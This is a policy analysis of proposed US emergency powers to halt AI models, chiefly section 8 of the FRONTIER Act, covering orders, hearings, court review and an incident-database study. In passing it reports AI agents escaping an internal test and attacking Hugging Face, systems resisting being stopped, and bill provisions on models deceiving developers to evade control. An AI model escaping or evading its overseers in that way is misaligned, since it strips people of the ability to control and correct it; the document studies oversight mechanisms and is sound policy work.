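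OpenAI's blueprint relies partly on liability, under which a developer could have to pay for severe harm its model causes. This gives developers a reason to be careful, but lawsuits mostly come after the damage, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

Eight days later, Anthropic published a framework alongside an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Khan, the two documents propose a testing regime like the one the Federal Aviation Administration runs for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models two days after publication. A testing regime would give developers a standard before release, which an emergency order by itself does not. But tests can miss problems, as they did with Fable 5's safeguards, so the power to reverse a deployment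 would still need rules on new evidence, hearings and time limits.

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for evaluators embedded in AI companies and coordinated checkpoints as capabilities grow. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. Perez objects that these measures concern the pace of development and do not establish who may stop a system already running.

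The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, relied mainly on transparency and outside audits. It would not require government approval before deployment, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. None of the main provisions on catastrophic risk that Bullock (2026) lists in *Congress Should Do Something* is an emergency power. Bullock also found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Section 8 of that bill contains an emergency power.

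*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed the shortest time limit. Senior officials named in the statute could order a company to halt a model's development, internal use or public release, or to make specific repairs. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

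This requires the government to go to court, so an order cannot remain in force merely because the company is afraid to sue or would rather negotiate. The order also comes before a judge while it is still in force, unlike the first Campbell order. However, government lawyers would have only three days to assemble technical evidence, some of it perhaps classified, for a judge who may know little about AI. The length of the fixed limit is also crucial, but ARI does not specify it. A dangerous model could return after a one-week limit because a court was slow, while a six-month limit would make the 72-hour deadline much less protective than it appears.

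| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Renewal | Review | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 bill | National security risk related to AI | The administrator at first, then the President | Two months without the President's approval; up to a year after a declaration | By Congress, after a year | Courts, with limits on overturning stricter rules | Annual report on the agency's work |
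| Atlantic Council | Broad, ongoing harm | BIS, on CAISI's written finding | 30 days | On new evidence | Appeal | Four committees within 48 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | No limit | Not needed | Petition to the Secretary; D.C. Circuit | Report, with no deadline |
| ARI | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior officials named in the statute | 72 hours | By a court | The same court, then appeal | — |
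| Anthropic's framework | A model fails its tests | Federal government | — | — | — | — |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No power to block a release | — | — | — | — | — |
| Great American AI Act draft | No emergency power listed | — | — | — | — | — |

These rules would have affected the June order in very different ways. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security probably could not have issued it, because Amazon had reported a weakness, not an incident. The Atlantic Council's rules would have required a finding of ongoing harm, which nobody had publicly shown. If officials had made that finding, the 30-day limit would not have shortened the order, which lasted 18 days, but Congress would have received the reasons for it by 14 June. Under ARI's blueprint, the government would have had to defend the order in court from 15 June. The Center's 2024 bill would have been the easiest for the government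 to use and would have given Anthropic the least protection.

ARI also endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act, although the bill lacks the time limit and court approval that ARI's own blueprint recommends. A group can reasonably support an imperfect bill to get some power enacted, but Congress would find it hard to add limits later if the President wanted to keep the broader power.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

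Perez studied whether people stop AI systems that cause harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding rules and applied the rules to the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified every incident separately from the other. Perez settled their disagreements under a procedure fixed in advance and decided the hardest cases personally.

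The models first classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187. They labeled the remaining 1,213 by what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether someone could have stopped it. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a California shopping mall knocked into a small child and then continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez classified the incident as one that nobody stopped.

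Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80%. Of the other 241, companies chose to stop the system in 76, governments ordered it stopped in 58, courts stopped it in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut it off in 34. An automatic mechanism inside the system, the nearest thing to a literal kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

Perez examined what was missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but lacked a necessary part, which was legal or institutional authority in 506 incidents and technology in 126. These totals seem to support giving officials more power. However, the missing part was more often technical for the systems that most resemble a dangerous frontier model. Among autonomous systems that pursued a goal over several steps, it was technical in 30 incidents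 and legal in only five. It was also technical in about 80% of incidents involving physical harm.

If the pattern holds for frontier models, a developer may be unable to carry out a shutdown that an official has full authority to order. This is a good argument for the first part of the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires companies to build and maintain that ability before an emergency. But 23 of the 30 technical gaps involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study offers little direct evidence about frontier models. It found only two cases in which a system resisted being stopped: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer and a chatbot that kept returning to the same political topic despite attempts to correct it.

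The 80% figure should also be treated with caution. The database collects things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include a system that someone stopped before it did damage. The split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on how deepfakes and other fabricated content are classified. Perez counted them as a legal problem because victims mainly lacked a remedy, but someone who thought that platforms could not reliably detect such content would count many of these cases as technical. The two models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop was possible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, five needed correcting.

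The 340 stops that people could have made, but did not make, show that authority and technology are not always enough for an emergency power to work. OSHA's long-unused power to issue emergency standards suggests the same. Someone also has to notice the danger, believe the evidence, and be willing to take the blame for a false alarm.

### Stopping powers in existing AI law

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stopping requirements in seven: the European Union's AI Act, one Californian law, one Vietnamese law, and two each from China and South Korea. Most of these concern a service or its use. For example, California's law requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. South Korea comes closer to an emergency power. The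 head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the law gives every agency the same power but makes none responsible for preparing to use it.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities have separate powers over "high-risk" systems. If such a system breaks the rules, they can give its operator up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, and they must restrict or ban it themselves if the operator does not. They can also demand changes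 to a system that obeys the rules but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar control, but only the people assigned to oversee the system may use it, not a public authority. The Commission's power over models concerns their availability on the European market, so it could be enough to cut off European users of a hosted model, but it would not stop people from using weights they had already downloaded.

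Perez recommends that lawmakers also give officials emergency authority over the infrastructure that AI systems run on. An order to a cloud company could stop a system whose developer was unable or unwilling to do so, and it could reach some copies of an open-weight model. In the Hugging Face attack, nobody outside OpenAI knew for days whose agents were responsible, so officials could not have named the right developer in an order, though they might have been able to identify the computers involved. An order to shut down those computers could also interrupt service for other customers who shared them.

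## The FRONTIER Act: how an order would begin, end and be renewed

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would require every emergency order to name a developer and a model. Perez would go further and let officials order a cloud company to shut down computers even when nobody knows whose AI system is running on them. Section 8 covers much that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out, including when an order ends and what officials must find before they renew it. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce act before anyone has suffered harm.

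Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). In August one of the cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam (D-VA), pushed for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted to add language on containing models, prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Committee approval would not guarantee a vote by the full House. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September.

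### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

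- It gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

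The single-incident rule could leave out some very large harms. Suppose criminals use a model to commit 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each. The victims lose $2 billion in total, but no single fraud comes near the threshold, so the Secretary would have to argue that the whole campaign was one incident. If the criminals also supervised the model closely, the thefts would fall outside the second category.

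In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic argued that other companies' public models could find the same software flaws. That argument would fail under the exclusion for public information, because information available only from other AI models does not count as already public. But the weapons category covers only help that is "not publicly available", and help from a competitor's public chatbot arguably is available. The sponsors could remove the inconsistency by using the same wording in both places.

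California law already has a definition of catastrophic risk that opens with the same words and thresholds, according to the copy published by Counsel Stack. California uses it mainly to decide which dangers developers must plan for and disclose. A loose definition does little harm there because a cautious developer would only write a longer report than necessary, but under section 8 it could force a product off the market.

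The bill also requires outside verifiers, but not the Secretary of Commerce, to consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Section 8 does not mention benefits, or the harm that a suspension could do to people who relied on the model. The Secretary could weigh that harm, as Califano did with phenformin, because section 8 says the Secretary "may" issue an order, but a Secretary who ignored it would not clearly break the law.

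### What "present or impending" adds

The Secretary may issue an order only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition is broader than the definition of a catastrophic risk. A risk can be present long before any harm occurs. For example, a reactor with sleeping operators is a risk tonight even if no accident happens for 20 years. Any model that meets the definition of a catastrophic risk today therefore poses a present one. The word "impending" adds risks that do not exist yet but soon will, perhaps from a model still in training.

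Suppose evaluators estimate a one-in-500 chance each year that terrorists will use a model to kill more than 50 people. If that chance is large enough to be "material", the risk is present now and the Secretary could suspend the model immediately, even though such an attack would happen on average only once in 500 years.

A court might well require the harm itself to be close. The bill's section on verifiers supports that narrower reading. A verifier that withdraws a favourable conclusion about a developer must report whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk, and this requirement would be odd if nearly every serious problem did. Judges also try to avoid interpretations that make a word useless, and since *Loper Bright* they owe the Secretary no deference on what "imminent" means. But a developer ordinarily could not challenge the Secretary's reading in court until the Secretary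 had issued a final order, so that reading would govern the first few weeks.

Judge Corcoran's approach in the phenformin case would be hard to apply here. He asked how much harm the drug would do during the ordinary process for withdrawing it, and the FRONTIER Act has no ordinary process for withdrawing a model. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* credits the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment, but objects that the developer still decides first whether to release a dangerous model. A verifier may recommend repairs, and the developer must explain what it will do about them. The bill does not expressly require the repairs, although Commerce might be able to require some by regulation.

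An official who thought a model's safeguards were poor, but did not expect a disaster soon, would therefore have few ways to stop the model without an emergency order, and a strong reason to read "imminent" broadly. The sponsors could weaken that incentive by requiring a substantial likelihood that the harm will occur before anyone can prevent it by other means. They could also give Commerce a slower, ordinary power to deal with unsafe models.

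### Where the evidence would come from

What the government learns about a developer depends on the developer's size, which the bill measures by revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Evidence it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | A report on each new model by the time of its release; reports of critical safety incidents |
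| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | The same, plus an annual outside audit and a summary, usually every three months, of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | The same, plus a licensed verifier's assessment at least every six months |

**Incident reports.** A critical safety incident can be unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or deception by a model to get around its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Neither condition applies to loss of control, which the bill does not define.

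OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the agents that escaped from its internal test and attacked Hugging Face. A developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face stopped it. Unless OpenAI had noticed the escape earlier, Commerce might not have heard about it until a week after the attack ended.

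When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours, but to a law enforcement agency and not to Commerce. The wording could also be read to mean that this report replaces the one to Commerce. The sponsors should correct this, because law enforcement agencies cannot issue an order under section 8 and the bill does not require them to alert the Secretary.

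**Referrals from verifiers.** Each very large developer must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that Commerce licenses to assess the developer's safety practices. If the verifier determines that a model fails the bill's safety standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary does not have to issue an order in response.

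No similar duty covers smaller developers. Their incident reports go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review them but has no express duty to pass them on to the Secretary. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research without earning any revenue. That company would not have to hire a verifier, because the requirement applies only to companies with both high revenue and high spending. King would extend it to companies that meet either condition.

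Developers would also choose their own verifiers. A verifier that makes a referral could lose a contract, and its client could lose a valuable product. King expects competition and the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers rigorous. Commerce's rules would require it to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to document problems, but it works only if Commerce finds out about the failures they miss.

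The Secretary could issue emergency orders as soon as the bill became law, but referrals would start later. Commerce would have 180 days to write its rules for verifiers. The largest developers would then have a year to hire a verifier, starting when Commerce first licensed one with room for a client. Even if Commerce issued that licence on day 180, referrals might not begin until about 18 months after enactment. ARI expects the market for verifiers to take years to develop.

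**Technical assessments.** If the Secretary has published methods for judging the kind of risk at issue, Commerce must apply them to the developer's case before the Secretary makes a full finding. This would make it harder to change the test to suit a particular company. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish methods, and a Secretary who publishes none can skip the assessment. King suggests that CAISI, the department's model-testing body, could supply methods that both government and industry respect.

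*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critical analysis of the bill, notes that a single line in the definitions creates the new Under Secretary's post. The bill gives the office no budget and no special authority to hire technical experts. It does not mention CAISI, although an earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and allowed it to pay experts more than the normal federal scale. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which the department's other under secretaries need.

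The Secretary must consult this official before making a finding but may overrule the official's advice. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could therefore make the finding despite the technical staff's objections. The Atlantic Council's proposal is stronger on this point because it requires a written finding from CAISI.

### Whether the government could investigate

Critics object that the bill compels developers to report but gives officials no general power to investigate. The Under Secretary could not issue a subpoena, enter an office or question employees. An incident report would only have to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, unless Commerce asks for more by regulation. At Peach Bottom, an NRC investigator spent a weekend interviewing people before the agency closed the plant. Commerce would have no clear authority to do the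 same at an AI company that refused to cooperate.

The text gives the government a limited way to investigate very large developers, in effect through their verifiers. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment of such a developer at any time, for instance after an incident. The developer must give its verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. King describes the verifiers as having visibility into a developer's "full operations and company records". The Under Secretary and the Attorney General may then see the full assessment and the material behind it.

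This is a good answer where it applies, but it would be slow in an emergency and does not cover a smaller company with a dangerous model. In that case, officials would have to rely on what the company volunteered or on another law, such as the Defense Production Act.

Employees could also supply evidence. ARI complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations of the law, though employees, like any member of the public, could confidentially report a critical safety incident. The bill does not protect employees from dismissal for making such a report, and the Under Secretary may choose not to read reports from the public.

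ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that private verifiers can never substitute for the government's authority to act when those verifiers fail. Section 8 provides that authority by letting the Secretary issue an order without a referral. But if a verifier misses a danger, the Secretary may therefore lack the evidence to justify an order.

### From a provisional order to a final one

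The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. This requires a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but not a full finding or a technical assessment.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must ordinarily notify the developer and give it a chance to be heard and to "cure", meaning to remove the danger on its own. If the risk is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing, serve the explanation with the order, and promptly offer the chance to cure afterwards. The bill sets no minimum period for these steps, so it would not clearly prohibit a deadline as short as the 90 minutes Anthropic reportedly got in June.

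The order's contents would be much better than those of Lutnick's letter. The Secretary would have to describe "with reasonable particularity" what creates the danger, set a timeline for compliance, and state the criteria for ending the order. The order would also have to describe any corrective action the developer could take to remove the danger. The Secretary could still issue an order if nobody yet knew how to correct the problem, which makes sense in an emergency because a danger without a known remedy may be the worst kind.

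An order takes effect when Commerce serves it, but its compliance timeline could let the developer withdraw the model in stages. This would give customers time to switch, as the 90-day wind-down did for phenformin patients. A provisional order could not last that long, so the Secretary would have to finish a 90-day wind-down under a final order.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is still in force, and must make a full written finding that includes the facts and the principal reasons. The Secretary must also have decided any request for a hearing, or the 10-day period for the developer to request one must have passed without a request. The Secretary therefore cannot keep a model suspended for more than 45 days on a preliminary determination alone.

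### What an order could cover

An order may restrict all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use. It may apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. For a model with a weakness like Fable 5's, the Secretary could prohibit public access until the developer installed a better filter, but let trusted security companies keep using the model. Lutnick had to base his restriction on nationality because he was using export law.

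The power over internal use matters because a developer usually runs its most capable models internally before it sells them. An order that covered only public products would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. But a complete ban on internal use could prevent the developer from testing a repair. The Secretary can make an exception for such testing, but the bill does not require one.

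Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers any version of the model made by changing its weights. The bill's examples include fine-tuning (further training on selected material), quantization (storing the weights less precisely so the model needs less computing power to run), pruning (removing parts of the model) and merging it with another model. Without this rule, a developer could avoid an order by making a trivial change and releasing the result under a new name.

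But the rule also covers repaired versions, so if a company fixed the flaw by retraining the model, the new version would stay suspended until the Secretary ended or changed the order. An order that applied only while a safeguard was missing would avoid this problem.

An order also covers later models trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations (the patterns of numbers it produces while working). This provision targets distillation, which can pass a dangerous ability from one model to another. But developers often train new models partly on text generated by older ones, so an order against one model could delay a company's next models even if they were safe. The bill does not specify how much training counts as substantial. The Secretary can exempt a derived model in the order, and should probably do so when its developer shows that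 it lacks the dangerous ability.

An order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, as well as anyone else who knows about the order and acts together with them in the restricted activity. A cloud company that knowingly kept running a suspended model for its developer would probably be bound. A competitor that had independently trained its own model on the restricted model's answers probably would not be, even though the order covers derived models, because the competitor is not acting together with the developer.

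**Released weights.** An order could not recall weights that a developer had already published, because downloaded copies run without the developer's help and their users are not acting together with the developer. The Secretary could order the developer to stop offering downloads and updates, and could perhaps issue separate orders against companies that retrained the weights, if they themselves counted as frontier developers. However, the Secretary could not find every private copy.

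An order would therefore be most valuable before a developer releases the weights. But the bill requires a report on a new model only "before, or concurrently with" its release. A developer could publish the weights and the report at the same time, and Commerce would learn of the danger too late. Large developers' summaries of internal risks might give some earlier warning. Requiring developers to notify Commerce a few weeks before releasing any weights would be more reliable, though it would also delay the release of harmless models.

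### A timetable for one year

Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order on a developer, and the developer waits until the deadline to request a hearing. The Secretary then takes all the time allowed to decide, rules against the developer, and keeps the model suspended for as long as possible.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves the provisional order, and it takes effect |
| 10 | The developer requests a hearing on the last permitted day |
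| 40 | The Secretary decides on the last permitted day, 30 days after receiving the request |
| 44 | The Secretary makes the first full finding and issues a final order |
| 134 | The Secretary makes a second full finding and renews the order |
| 224 | The Secretary makes a third full finding and renews it again |
| 314 | The Secretary makes a fourth full finding and renews it again |
| 404 | The order lapses unless the Secretary makes a fifth full finding |

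A provisional order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the decision on the hearing request, whichever comes first. In this example, the seven days would end on day 47, so the 45-day limit applies and the Secretary has less than a week after the decision to issue the final order. A developer can shorten the provisional order by asking for a hearing sooner. If it asks on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the order lapses by day 38 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one.

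Restricting a model for a full year therefore takes one provisional order, one final order and three renewals. The final order and each renewal require a full finding, so the Secretary must make four. A developer that does not request a hearing would be worse off by a month or so at most. The Secretary could then issue the final order as early as day 11, and the third renewal would lapse on day 371, so a year would still require four findings.

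Suppose the developer requests a hearing on day 10, but the Secretary has still not decided on day 45. The provisional order lapses, and the Secretary can no longer issue a final order, because a provisional order must be in force at the time. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order against the same or substantially similar activity unless it rests on "materially different" facts and circumstances. New test results might qualify, but the Secretary's own delay would not.

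A decision between day 40 and day 45 would miss the deadline but could still lead to a final order, although the developer would probably challenge it. An earlier request would give the Secretary more time between the deadline and the end of the provisional order. If the developer asked on day 1, the decision would be due on day 31 and could be up to two weeks late before the provisional order lapsed.

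This rule gives officials a strong reason to decide promptly, which the NRC did not have at Peach Bottom. But if they miss the deadline, the public bears the risk. The developer of a model that could help someone make a pathogen could put it back on sale on day 46 because a hearing had overrun, even though the model was no safer. The bill also does not let the two sides agree to extend the 45 days. If a developer asked for another week to study complicated evidence, the Secretary might have to refuse so that the case did not lapse, even if the extra week would have led to a better decision. Allowing a short extension with the developer's consent would fix this without weakening the limit.

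The same problem can arise at each renewal. If the Secretary misses the deadline on day 134 in the example, the final order lapses, and the Secretary needs materially different facts to begin again.

### Ending an order early

The Secretary must rescind all or part of an order when the developer meets the order's criteria or when the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order. Judging the risk without the order is sensible, since a suspended model may look harmless only because nobody is using it.

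The developer may apply for rescission at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days and give written reasons. A developer that repaired its model in the first week could therefore have an answer by day 21, while the hearing decision might not come until day 40. After refusing one application, the Secretary may reject another without full consideration unless it rests substantially on new facts or on evidence that was not reasonably available before.

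However, missing the 14-day deadline would have no automatic consequence. The order would continue, and silence would count as neither a refusal nor an approval. The AI Kill Switch Act at least treats silence as a refusal after five days, so the company knows the outcome.

The bill requires the Secretary to write criteria for rescinding an order, but it does not require them to be measurable or achievable. A criterion such as "the developer blocks this technique in 99% of tests" would give engineers a target, and an outside evaluator could check whether they had met it. If the criterion were instead "the developer shows that the model is safe", the decision would be left almost entirely to the Secretary.

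### How the limits compare

The 90-day limit on final orders matches the limit on a public health emergency declaration and on the Energy Department's orders to keep power plants open. The match may be a coincidence, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office doesn't name any health or nuclear law as a model for the limits. The 45-day limit is longer than the 30 days that the surface-mining law in *Hodel* allowed before a public hearing, but NRC orders don't have to expire.

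These laws differ more in what officials must do at the end of each period than in the number of days. Section 319 lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services renew an emergency on the same facts, while the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to make a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal" and apply any published technical methods again. A one-sentence notice like the opioid renewal of March 2026 would not be enough. Keeping a model suspended for 986 days, as long as Peach Bottom's Unit 3 was shut, would require 11 full findings on the timetable above.

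But the bill sets no limit on renewals, and the Secretary who issued the order would make every new finding. The bill does not require the Secretary to answer the best evidence against renewal, which was the weakness in the Campbell orders. The DEA can begin a process to make a temporary drug ban permanent, but the Secretary would have no equivalent process. If a model remained dangerous for years, the Secretary could only keep renewing the emergency order, let it lapse, or ask Congress for a new law.

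The Alliance for a Better Future praised the FRONTIER Act's "meaningful emergency response authority" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In the same collection, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he noted that it still had flaws.

As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, a growing number of dangerous models may fall below the bill's computing threshold, which Commerce cannot lower. King would let officials raise or lower the threshold, and would also cover models that score highly enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

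## The FRONTIER Act: hearings, courts, Congress and other federal powers

A developer that receives a provisional order has 10 days to ask the Commerce Department for a hearing. This is the only hearing Section 8 provides, and in most cases the developer cannot go to court until the Secretary issues a final order.

| | Provisional order | Final order | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing at Commerce | If the developer asks within 10 days | No | No |
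| Ordinary court review | Only once a final order exists | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to Congress | Within 3 days | Within 3 days | Within 3 days |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions | Required, with redactions |

### The hearing

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order, including any technical assessment. By contrast, the recipient of an NRC order has to prepare its challenge without the agency's files, and Anthropic said that in June it received only verbal evidence. The Secretary could still withhold evidence that he or she saw but did not rely on, such as a test in which the model refused to help. The bill also sets no deadline for disclosure, so a developer might first see a complicated assessment on the morning of the hearing.

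The hearing provision does not mention classified material, although the provisions on Congress and publication allow for secrets. If an order relied on intercepted terrorist messages, the Secretary would apparently have to show them to the developer. The sponsors could amend the provision to let lawyers with security clearances read such evidence on the developer's behalf.

The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The NRC's judges apply the same test to immediately effective orders, and it can be met without proving that an allegation is more likely true than false. Suppose testers find that a model explains one difficult step in making a toxin, but experts disagree about whether an amateur could manage the other steps. The Secretary could think the developer slightly more likely to be right and still uphold the order. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori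 Trahan refers to the "burden of justifying the order", which suggests a stricter test than the text sets.

A low standard is reasonable for an order that lasts 45 days at most. But after deciding the hearing request, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and keep renewing it. Those later orders need full findings, but the bill sets no standard of proof for them and gives the developer no hearing on them. In the timetable for a year-long restriction, the hearing decision comes on day 40 and the model could stay suspended until day 404.

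The evidence may change a great deal in that time. If the developer fixes the original weakness and testers then find another, the bill does not clearly prevent the Secretary from renewing the order because of the new one. The developer could apply for rescission, but the Secretary would not have to share the evidence or bear the burden of proof. The sponsors could provide for a hearing whenever a renewal relies on substantially new evidence. There would usually be time for one during the 90 days before the renewal.

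The Secretary may appoint a hearing officer but still makes the final decision. The bill does not require the officer to come from outside the team that prepared the order. The Administrative Procedure Act separates investigators from judges in formal hearings, but generally only where a statute calls for a decision "on the record", and section 8 lacks those words. This is probably constitutional, because the Supreme Court held in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) that an agency does not violate due process merely by investigating a case and then deciding it. But the NRC's procedure is fairer, because a separate panel of judges rules first and sometimes rules against the agency's staff.

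The Act also leaves unclear what a developer gets if it wins a hearing. Another part of section 8 implies that a hearing can set an order aside, but the hearing provision doesn't require the Secretary to do so. A provisional order might therefore stay in force for up to seven days after a ruling that the evidence was inadequate, and the Secretary could use that time to issue a final order on new evidence.

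### When a court could intervene

Under the bill, a provisional order is not final agency action, and no court has the power to review or suspend one until the Secretary issues a final order. If the Secretary never does, perhaps because the developer gives in, the provisional order never receives ordinary court review.

An exception covers claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could argue immediately that Congress may not let an official suspend a model without a prior hearing. But it might not be able to argue that the Secretary had used a valid law to punish it for criticising the President, because that is a complaint about one order, not the statute. A judge might still hear the second claim, since the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be clear if it wants to bar courts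 from hearing constitutional claims. The sponsors could avoid the dispute by extending the exception to every constitutional claim.

One reason to keep courts out at first is that a judge with little knowledge of AI would have a thin record and might have only hours to decide whether a possibly dangerous model should go back online. The NRC's rules also keep courts out at first, but for less time, because a company can sue as soon as the agency's judges uphold an order's immediate effect. Section 8 could likewise let a developer sue once the Secretary has ruled after the hearing.

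After a final order or a renewal, a developer can sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days and move as quickly as possible, and the losing side has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The bill sets no deadline for a ruling, but a judge could plausibly decide a case filed on day 44 of the timetable before the first renewal on day 134.

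The court would ask whether the order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. This standard leaves most technical judgments to the Secretary, but the court could set aside a finding that ignored contrary test results. The developer could also challenge each renewal separately. A customer that depended on the model might be able to sue too, because the bill does not limit these suits to developers.

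Filing a suit does not suspend the order. Courts can ordinarily stay (pause) a government action while they consider a case if the challenger will probably win, would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and the public interest allows it. Under section 8, however, the court may stay a final order "only if the court determines" that the order is unlawful. Read literally, this means that a judge who thought the developer had an 80% chance of winning would have to leave the order in force until the end of the case.

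### A nineteen-day order

Users of Anthropic's Fable 5 lost access on 12 June 2026 and got it back on 1 July. Suppose section 8 had been law and Lutnick had served a provisional order instead of his export-control letter. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 13 June, he could have waited until 13 July to decide, almost two weeks after access returned. Anthropic would have done better to apply for rescission on 13 June, because Lutnick would have had to answer in writing by 27 June.

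No court would have reached the ordinary legal questions, because Lutnick could not have issued a final order before deciding the hearing request, and he lifted the restriction first. A judge would have had to dismiss the suit that Legion LegalTech filed on 23 June, unless it challenged the statute itself as unconstitutional. Anthropic could not have forced a final order by skipping the hearing, because Lutnick would then have been allowed, but not required, to issue one from 23 June.

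A Secretary who expects to lose in court can therefore keep a provisional order in force, negotiate, and rescind it before day 45. If a model earns $20 million a day, those 45 days could cost its developer $900 million, and the bill provides no compensation. The Secretary could not do this repeatedly, because a second provisional order against the same activity requires materially different facts.

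Anthropic would still have learned more from a section 8 order than it did from Lutnick's letter. Lutnick would also have had to publish his reasons for rescinding the order, whereas in fact he listed Anthropic's commitments in a letter to the company.

### What Congress would receive

Within three days of issuing or renewing an order, the Secretary must send a copy to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Judiciary Committees of both chambers. The Secretary must include the reasons for the order, any technical assessment and, if the developer got no warning, the explanation for that. When an order ends or a court blocks it, the Secretary has seven days to tell the committees why.

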